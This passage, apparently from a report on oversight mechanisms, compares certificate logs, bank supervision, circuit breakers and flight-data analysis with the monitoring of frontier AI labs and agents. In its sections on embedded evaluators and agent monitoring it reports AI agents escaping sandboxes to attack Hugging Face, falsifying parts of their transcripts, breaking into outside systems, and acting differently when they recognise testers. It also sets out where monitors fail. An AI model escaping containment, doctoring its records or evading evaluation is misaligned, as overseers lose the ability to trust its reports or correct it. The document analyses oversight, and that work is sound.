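4. The browser checks the receipts and refuses the connection if there are too few. Chrome requires at least two, from different operators.
5. Anyone can read the logs. A bank can search them for its own web address and discover a certificate that it never ordered.

The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without detection. The method uses hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone changes the data. The server hashes each certificate, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, stands for the entire log. Changing any old certificate would change the root. To prove that the log contains a certificate, the server supplies only the hashes that link it to the root, one for each round of pairing. A log of a billion certificates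 needs about 30 rounds, so the proof is less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's.

A dishonest operator could still show one version of its log to the bank and another to the bank's customers. But operators sign their roots, so anyone who saw two inconsistent roots would have proof of the fraud. Signed orders protected Lamport's generals in the same way, and both protections work only if people compare what they have received.

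The logs soon exposed improper certificates from a much larger authority than DigiNotar. In September 2015, Google found logged certificates for its own addresses that it had never requested. A subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued them as a test. Chrome had required certificates of this type to be logged since that January. Symantec reported 23 test certificates, but Google found more within a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec then looked again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 addresses, and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. In January 2017, an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, used the logs to find another batch.

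Google then proposed withdrawing trust from Symantec altogether. Symantec called Google's account "exaggerated and misleading", and it had some reason to question Google's impartiality. Google made the most popular browser, ran several of the logs and had just set up its own certificate authority. But Symantec couldn't dispute the certificates in the logs, because anyone could look them up. The two companies mainly disputed how many other certificates Symantec's partners had issued without proper checks. The logs couldn't settle that, because they don't show whether anyone checked an applicant's identity.

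Google found the first test certificates within days, whereas the false Google certificate of 2011 had gone unnoticed by the public for about seven weeks. But Chrome did not reject the last of Symantec's old certificates until October 2018, three years after the discovery, because a large share of the web's secure sites needed time to replace them. Browser makers had been able to stop trusting DigiNotar within days because it was small.

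### Silicon Valley Bank and regulatory capture

Bank supervisors have more formal independence than any of these checkers. At the largest US banks, federal examiners work on the premises or follow one bank full time. The bank can't dismiss them, withhold its records or refuse to pay the fees that cover part of the cost. Close supervision seems to reduce risk. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared the biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of the same size elsewhere. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans, and they did not grow more slowly or make less profit.

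Bank examiners may find a fault and still not get the bank to fix it. Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of technology firms, mostly in accounts too large for deposit insurance to cover, and had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

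Federal Reserve examiners had identified many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed. According to an April 2023 review by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. In November 2021, examiners told the bank that its plans for sudden withdrawals were weak. In 2022, the bank's own models showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, and management responded by changing the models' assumptions. In August 2022, examiners began drafting a formal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. They had not delivered it when the bank collapsed seven months later.

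Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, attributed supervisors' delay in acting on Silicon Valley Bank to a culture that put the burden of proof on them. Staff described pressure to gather more evidence before they acted, and the Fed had loosened its rules for banks of this size in 2019. Others suspected regulatory capture because the bank's chief executive sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank, until the day the bank failed. Fed rules keep such directors out of supervision, and no evidence has emerged that he influenced it.

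The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry cares far more about the rules it lives under than any one member of the public does, so it puts more effort into influencing the regulator and usually gets its way. A regulator may hope for a well-paid job in the industry, for example, or depend on politicians whom the industry funds. The law professor James Kwak later described a subtler kind, cultural capture, in which regulators can come to see matters as the industry does without any bribe or job offer, because they regard its people as colleagues, respect their expertise, or spend their days with them. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture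 set in."

Regulatory capture is hard to prove, because a timid or understaffed regulator can cause the same delays as a captured one. Slow procedure explains Barr's evidence on Silicon Valley Bank at least as well as capture does. US bank regulators still rotate their lead examiners every few years, partly so that they don't grow too close to one bank.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

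For AI, the US government has so far left most of these arrangements to the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarizes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning models among the most capable in existence, should set up four layers of controls and audits:

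1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
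4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

The design resembles what large banks already have, with risk managers, internal auditors, external auditors and a board committee. Recent events prompted its language about break-ins. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

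The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

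Since the company sets up all four layers, they may all fail for the same reason. If its logs omit an incident, the control team, the internal checkers, the outside auditor and the board can all miss it. Only the third layer brings in people from outside the company, so effective oversight depends heavily on what they can see and report.

### Embedded evaluators

Two weeks before the Accord, Anthropic had committed to stronger outside checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company. They would report incidents, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent.

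Evaluators themselves had been asking for something similar. Until recently they could often test only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why such tests cover too little and come too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could do damage there, for example by sabotaging its successor. Much of the risk also depends on things that a test of the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use and what staff do after an alarm. Apollo's main example, an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, began well before there was a final version to test.

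Models may also behave differently when they recognize a tester. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI laboratory, though the average effect was small. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behavior harder to spot. An evaluator inside the company could study records of ordinary use as well as tests.

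#### What the companies have put in place

Anthropic began to carry out its commitment in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. SecureBio and Accenture also work with Anthropic as evaluators, and the company is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

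Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with that team. According to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The evaluators may publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, the company can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

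OpenAI followed on November 16 by reaching agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

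Amodei's comparison with banking is useful partly because the two arrangements differ so much:

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The regulator | Anthropic invited METR |
| Who pays? | The regulator, partly from compulsory fees | METR's donors |
| Who grants access? | The law | Anthropic |
| Who may publish? | Nobody, in most cases: findings are confidential | METR, subject to redactions |
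| Who can act? | The regulator | Anthropic |

METR has more freedom to publish than a bank examiner and no power to order anything. Publication is therefore its main means of influence.

#### Access

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". He argued that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors most need access to people. They also need the right experts, since in his view a team can't audit a job that none of its members knows how to do. Qualified people are scarce. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face also said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

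Anthropic's terms partly meet this objection, since evaluators can talk to its staff. METR had already interviewed researchers for its assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work. That assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, so it began before the six evaluators moved in. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive the chance to try unreleased models itself.

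Conversations with OpenAI employees are of limited use to Apollo because it may not publish anything based on them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer said that her team had ignored an alarm, but no log showed it and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo could not report what she said. It could still tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions.

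#### Redaction

Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to redact information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Chiodo thought a company that asks for this in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei in effect replied that Anthropic may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavorable. That did not satisfy Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, who told Krywko that redactions would depend on politics and commercial interests rather than technical considerations.

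METR's experience so far supports both sides. Unfavorable findings have reached the public. In May, before any evaluators had moved in, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covered whether its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey Anthropic relied on was small and badly framed, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". In response, Anthropic planned changes to the report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

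The second review also shows why inside access matters, since only someone who had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report could point out how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup of its research was "not yet" a factor of 2, but in the private version, as Brinsa recounts, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

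Readers can't check much of METR's separate assessment of how much Anthropic's AI progress has sped up, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that rivals could use to speed up their own progress.

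His defense is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster AI development is unlikely to make AI safer. But the facts that would help rivals move faster also show how fast a company is moving, so the rule against redacting unfavorable findings doesn't protect the evidence that matters most here. Bank supervision can work despite secrecy because the examiner who reads a bank's confidential files works for an agency that can restrict the bank. When METR reads such a file and can't publish it, nobody outside Anthropic can act on it. Showing the unredacted evidence to a government body with legal powers would keep it from competitors without leaving Anthropic to decide what to do about it.

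#### Cultural capture

Edwards called the plan to seat auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo said the auditors would get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and soon find it hard to criticize people who had become almost their friends. This is the mechanism Kwak described, and bank supervisors, the precedent Amodei chose, are among its best-known examples.

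In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR had a conflict of interest before anyone was given a desk at Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would have to recuse itself under the rules that apply to accountants. He adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

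METR's refusal of industry money addresses part of this concern, and the May review is some evidence that friendship has not kept it from speaking up. Neither shows what will happen after two years in the building. Other evaluators are less financially independent. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025, 32% of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. Transluce lets no funder control what it publishes, has carried out no paid evaluations, and follows a standard that requires evaluators to have a conflict-of-interest policy. Disclosure lets readers discount Transluce's findings if they wish, but Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though the regulator knew who was paying them.

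The remedies that worked elsewhere would also suit AI. Companies could let an outside body assign evaluators and rotate them between laboratories. A second team could repeat a sample of the evaluators' work, as the engineers in Gujarat did. Rotation has a drawback when each company's systems take months to learn, and there are few evaluators.

Even an evaluator who resists capture may change little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions about what to develop. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had made 31 findings and had legal authority over the bank, but it still failed. METR has no legal right to stay at Anthropic and cannot make the company follow its advice, although Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) has since proposed writing embedded evaluators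 into law.

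## Anomaly detection and automatic stops

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were still drafting an agreement about its weaknesses when the bank collapsed. An automatic stop avoids that kind of delay because people decide beforehand what should trigger the stop.

These systems mostly work through the same steps, and any step can fail:

1. Software records activity, such as share orders or an AI agent's commands. Nobody can detect what it leaves out.
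2. Engineers define what is normal, by setting limits or by having a program learn from past records. The definition goes out of date when the system changes.
3. A program scores new activity by how far it departs from normal. Harm made up of many ordinary-looking actions gets a low score.
4. An alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold. If the threshold is too low, false alarms bury the real ones. If it is too high, faults get through.
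5. Software halts the activity or passes the case to a person. The halt may come too late or do damage of its own, and the person may lack the authority to act.

Normal behavior is especially hard to define for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude lost money, partly because it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Shops sometimes sell at a loss, so a monitor that scored each sale separately might have flagged nothing, while one that tracked the machine's balance would have done better.

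### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million runs, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. The detector is very accurate, but harmful runs are so rare that even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones swamps them. Catching 100% of harmful runs instead of 99% would barely change this. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make about 1 alarm in 11 real.

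If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, one reviewer needs more than four working weeks to check them all. She may also stop expecting to find anything. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like screening bags at an airport. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1 image in 100 did. If reviewers of AI alarms also missed 30%, the detector and its reviewers together would catch about 7 of the 10 harmful runs.

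A second detector can reduce the number of alarms a person has to review. If the first detector raises 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, and the second keeps 99% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, about 10 of each remain, so about half the alarms the reviewer sees are real. This assumes the two detectors make mistakes independently, but the errors of AI models are often correlated.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it will flag about 1% of harmless ten-action runs and about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of harmless 1,000-action runs. A detector that was good enough for last year's agents could therefore become useless as tasks get longer, even if its error rate per action stays the same.

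How many false alarms an overseer can accept depends on how much harm a wrong stop does. Pausing 1,000 harmless runs in a million matters little if the agents can simply resume.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The program's operators set it to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

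This made it dangerous to rely on volume. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program sold faster because it reacted to heavy trading whether or not buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

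By 2:45:28, buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contract trades, then paused trading for five seconds, as Kirilenko and colleagues recount in *The Flash Crash*. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the selling program kept running for several more minutes.

Individual shares had no such coordinated pause, and some kept falling. Many trading firms withdrew because of safety thresholds they had set in their own systems, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes. Each firm had good reason to stop, but with so many gone, orders were filled at placeholder prices that dealers had posted without expecting to trade at them. Some shares sold for less than a penny and others for $100,000. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several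 stocks, including the consulting firm Accenture, but according to CME Group, orders went to other venues. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. The exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades.

Market-wide circuit breakers had existed since 1988, but the regulators' findings quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report* confirm that none operated that day. They required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10%, and it was down about 9% at its lowest point. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their full findings, partly because no single record of all the trading existed. They later ordered one, the Consolidated Audit Trail.

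### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when a measurement crosses a set limit. In June 2010, within weeks of the crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% in five minutes. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said this would "provide time for buyers and sellers to trade at rational prices", according to the SEC Historical Society. But the pause came only after a bad trade, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy stock, as happened to the Washington Post Company within a week.

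In 2013 the exchanges began to replace these pauses with price bands, which prevent trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the past five minutes, usually 5% for large companies. Trading in a stock pauses only if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, so the bands can block an absurd price without stopping trading. But when many prices moved at once on August 24, 2015, the bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose holdings were not trading.

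The market-wide breakers changed too. They now measure the S&P 500 against the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts all US share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day. (After 3:25 p.m. only the 20% limit applies.) The pandemic tested them four times in March 2020:

| Date | 7% limit crossed | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
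| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading on time. After each halt, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes, and the second-to-second swings in quoted prices soon subsided. But CME, where the related futures trade, did not receive the automatic signal. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

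The exchanges that run the circuit breakers reached this conclusion, with advice from large trading firms. We also can't observe what would have happened on those days without the halts, and central banks were intervening at the same time, so the effect of the halts is hard to separate from theirs.

#### Whether a nearby limit hastens selling

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell while they still can, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing modeled a market with a circuit breaker in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* and found that prices swing more as they near the limit, which makes a halt more likely.

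China seemed to demonstrate the effect in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when the fall reached 7%. On the breaker's first day, January 4, the index was down 5% in the early afternoon and 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On January 7, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and the pause took up most of that time. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

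In the United States, by contrast, the WFE, the trade body for the world's exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020 rather than rush to sell. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found mixed results for the same halts. Prices were more volatile right after the market reopened, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

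The design of the two breakers may explain much of the difference. After the first halt, Chinese investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them selling until the next day. American investors had six points before another 15-minute pause, and 13 before the market closed for the day. Chinese shares had also swung so much in 2015 that a 5% fall was not unusual. The evidence suggests that limits should be set well beyond ordinary price movements and far apart from each other. The American halts all came in one extraordinary month, however, so they do not rule out that a breaker can hasten selling.

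### Knight Capital and checks before the order

A circuit breaker that measures prices can miss a firm whose software is out of control. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest US share dealers, started using new code to route customers' orders. A technician had copied the code to only seven of eight servers. It reused a flag, a marker on certain orders, that had activated a function Knight abandoned years before. The eighth server still had that function, so the flag activated it, and the server kept sending orders into the market without checking whether it had already filled the customer's request.

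In about 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost about $460 million. Most of the 154 stocks involved moved by less than 10%, so price limits were little help.

Knight's computers detected an error before the market opened and sent staff 97 emails mentioning it, but nobody had set these messages up as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, where the old function was also still present. Orders with the flag kept arriving, so all eight servers began to malfunction.

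Checking each order before it reaches the market can prevent this kind of loss. The check compares the order with limits on price, size and the firm's total exposure, and blocks any order that exceeds them. The SEC had required brokers to have such controls since its Market Access Rule of 2010. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unexplained positions piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. In 2014, after several outages at exchanges, including a three-hour failure of Nasdaq's price feed, the SEC also set standards for the exchanges' own systems.

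### Timeouts, staged releases and rollback

Large computing services routinely use automatic stops. The simplest is the timeout. Each machine sends a regular signal, and the others treat it as failed if the signal doesn't arrive in time. A shorter timeout reduces how long customers wait for a dead machine, but makes it more likely that a machine that is merely slow will be treated as failed.

Hayashibara and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a level of suspicion:

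φ = −log₁₀(p)

Here p is the chance that a healthy machine's signal would be at least this late, estimated from its past signals. At φ = 3, p is 1 in 1,000, so ten thousand machines that each signal once a second produce about ten false suspicions every second. At φ = 8, the default in the widely used database Cassandra, they produce about nine a day. If each machine fails once in three years, there are also about nine true failures a day, so roughly half the alarms are real. In practice, delays often come in bursts, which makes the estimate of p less reliable.

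Staged releases, which CrowdStrike adopted after its outage, apply the same idea to new software. Engineers compare errors on the first machines to receive the release with errors on those still running the old version, and continue only if the rates are similar. If they aren't, an automatic rollback can restore the old version. Suppose one request in 1,000 normally fails and a faulty release doubles that rate. After 1,000 requests, engineers would expect two failures instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. After 10,000, they would expect 20 instead of 10, and a sound release would produce at least 20 only about once in 300 times.

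Rare harms take much longer to show up. If 10 AI agent runs in a million are harmful, a trial of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none. Rollback also has limits. Knight's attempt failed because the staff restored the old code without stopping the orders that activated it. Rollback can't unsend an email or undo a data theft, and developers can't recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it.

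Automatic stops can also make a fault worse. On October 4, 2021, a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from each other. A tool was meant to block such commands, but a bug let this one through. The servers that direct users to Facebook were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centers. That rule makes sense when one server has a bad connection, but this time all the servers withdrew at once, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

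### Flight data

Aviation uses the early steps of the chain but usually leaves out the automatic halt, since an aircraft in flight has nowhere safe to stop. International rules require airlines to routinely analyze flight data from aircraft heavier than 27 tonnes. Recorders store hundreds of measurements or more from each flight, and software searches them for events the airline has defined, such as approaching too fast or descending too steeply. An analyst rules out faulty sensors, and often a pilots' representative rather than a manager contacts the crew.

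This process takes days or weeks, which is fast enough to find a runway where crews regularly arrive too high and change the procedure before anyone crashes. Pilots cooperate partly because the data seldom leads to punishment. In the United States, the FAA may not use data from approved programs against airlines or their staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

Fixed limits find only events someone thought to define. Researchers at NASA and elsewhere have therefore built programs that learn what flights usually look like and pick out the unusual ones. Experts still have to decide which are dangerous, because many flights are unusual for harmless reasons, such as a detour around a storm.

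### Monitoring AI agents

AI developers have moved from reviewing agents' actions afterwards toward detecting misconduct as it happens. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents, but only after each session had ended. Suspicious cases then went to human reviewers. Monitoring after a session can reveal a pattern of misbehavior but can't prevent the first harmful act. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* pointed out that as agents carry out longer tasks with real tools, less time passes between a bad decision and the harm it causes.

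The attack on Hugging Face in July showed the harm that a gap in monitoring can do. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts OpenAI's later statement that its current monitoring, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, though a monitor that a company has improved since an incident should be expected to catch that incident. The warning would also have helped only if someone had responded to it.

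The investigation also exposed a weakness in the records. METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and written. Henry reports that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, all on a small scale, and that METR could not rule out having missed better attempts. An overseer therefore needs records that the agents cannot alter, like the append-only logs used for web certificates.

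OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the several layers of monitoring the company had by October. Probes read a model's internal activity, and a second model reviews its behavior. An investigating agent and further automated investigation follow, and then people respond. This sequence helps with the base-rate problem because a company can run checks that need little computation on everything and reserve more intensive ones for the few cases that look suspicious. OpenAI tests the layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which, like planted faults, cover only known kinds of misbehavior. It also audits current traffic.

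OpenAI combines monitoring with sandboxes, alignment tests and safeguards that, like the checks on share orders, block an action, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one of three methods, along with fixed tests and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, and explains where each falls short.

Anthropic is similarly cautious. Its monitors have relied largely on what models write, including their step-by-step reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warned that this approach may stop working well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now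 runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough yet to be the main defense. A company that gave its agents more privileges because it had such monitors would be relying on them too early.

Decisions to halt a whole model still rest with people. When an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways, the company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring, according to its own account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. This was in effect a staged release, and it worked because few people had access when the problem appeared. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI stopped training its Astra model for two weeks and held back a larger training run while it put new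 safeguards in place. No outside rule set the limit at which OpenAI had to stop.

Governments have few systems of this kind. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act relies on intermittent oversight, which doesn't give regulators suitable tools for monitoring agents or intervening in their actions. Published figures would at least let outsiders see how well companies do this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a regular measure of how well the company can oversee its agents' actions and intervene in them, and gives first results from Anthropic's systems.

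### Systems that others depend on

A stock exchange can halt trading for 15 minutes because the shares will still be there when it reopens. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) argues that overseers can't pause AI in finance the same way. Once banks depend on AI to function, switching it off may cause more disruption than leaving it on. Many institutions' systems also interact, so stopping one changes the conditions for the others. He adds that an AI system may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it, much as traders may sell early when they see a halt coming.

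This argument about dependence applies most strongly where nobody has kept an alternative to the AI. A bank can go a week without the AI that drafts its reports, but if it has dismissed the people who used to manage its cash, it can't switch off the AI that replaced them, even if its emergency plan requires it to. Danielsson doubts promises that a human will always be involved, because firms will find it hard to resist large savings.

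Overseers can keep it possible to stop a system by requiring firms to have a fallback and use it. Netflix wrote a program, Chaos Monkey, that randomly shuts down the company's working servers during office hours, so engineers have to build services that survive the loss. US exchanges rehearse market-wide halts four times a year. While preparing for a 2019 test, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a 20% fall, and they have since agreed on one procedure. A bank could run a comparable drill by operating for a day without its main AI system, which would be expensive but would show whether it could use the off switch.

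Where switching off would do too much damage, Danielsson proposes automatic support. A central bank would commit in advance to intervene when prices fall by a set amount, without waiting for a committee to meet. Banks' AI systems would then have no reason to settle on strategies that pay off only if prices fall further. But if the central bank set the threshold badly, firms could take larger risks expecting a rescue, or push prices down to trigger the intervention.

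## Incident reporting and accident investigation

Automatic stops work only on the kinds of failure someone has anticipated. People learn about other kinds mostly when something goes wrong. Aviation has the most thorough methods for turning these failures into rules.

### From a crash to a binding rule

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, takes charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders. The recorders store flight data and cockpit sound in memory built to survive fire and impact. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions contribute engineers and pilots, because they know the aircraft best, but the board excludes their lawyers and writes the conclusions itself. It usually publishes the basic facts within about a month and the probable cause a year or two later. US law bars the use of its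 conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

The board then recommends changes, mostly to the FAA, which decides whether to require them. The FAA must respond to the recommendations but can reject them, and it has accepted roughly four in five. When it agrees that a type of aircraft is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which bars airlines from flying the aircraft after a set date unless they have made the required repair.

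A failure early in this process affects everything after it. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the event because nobody switched it off in time. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours.

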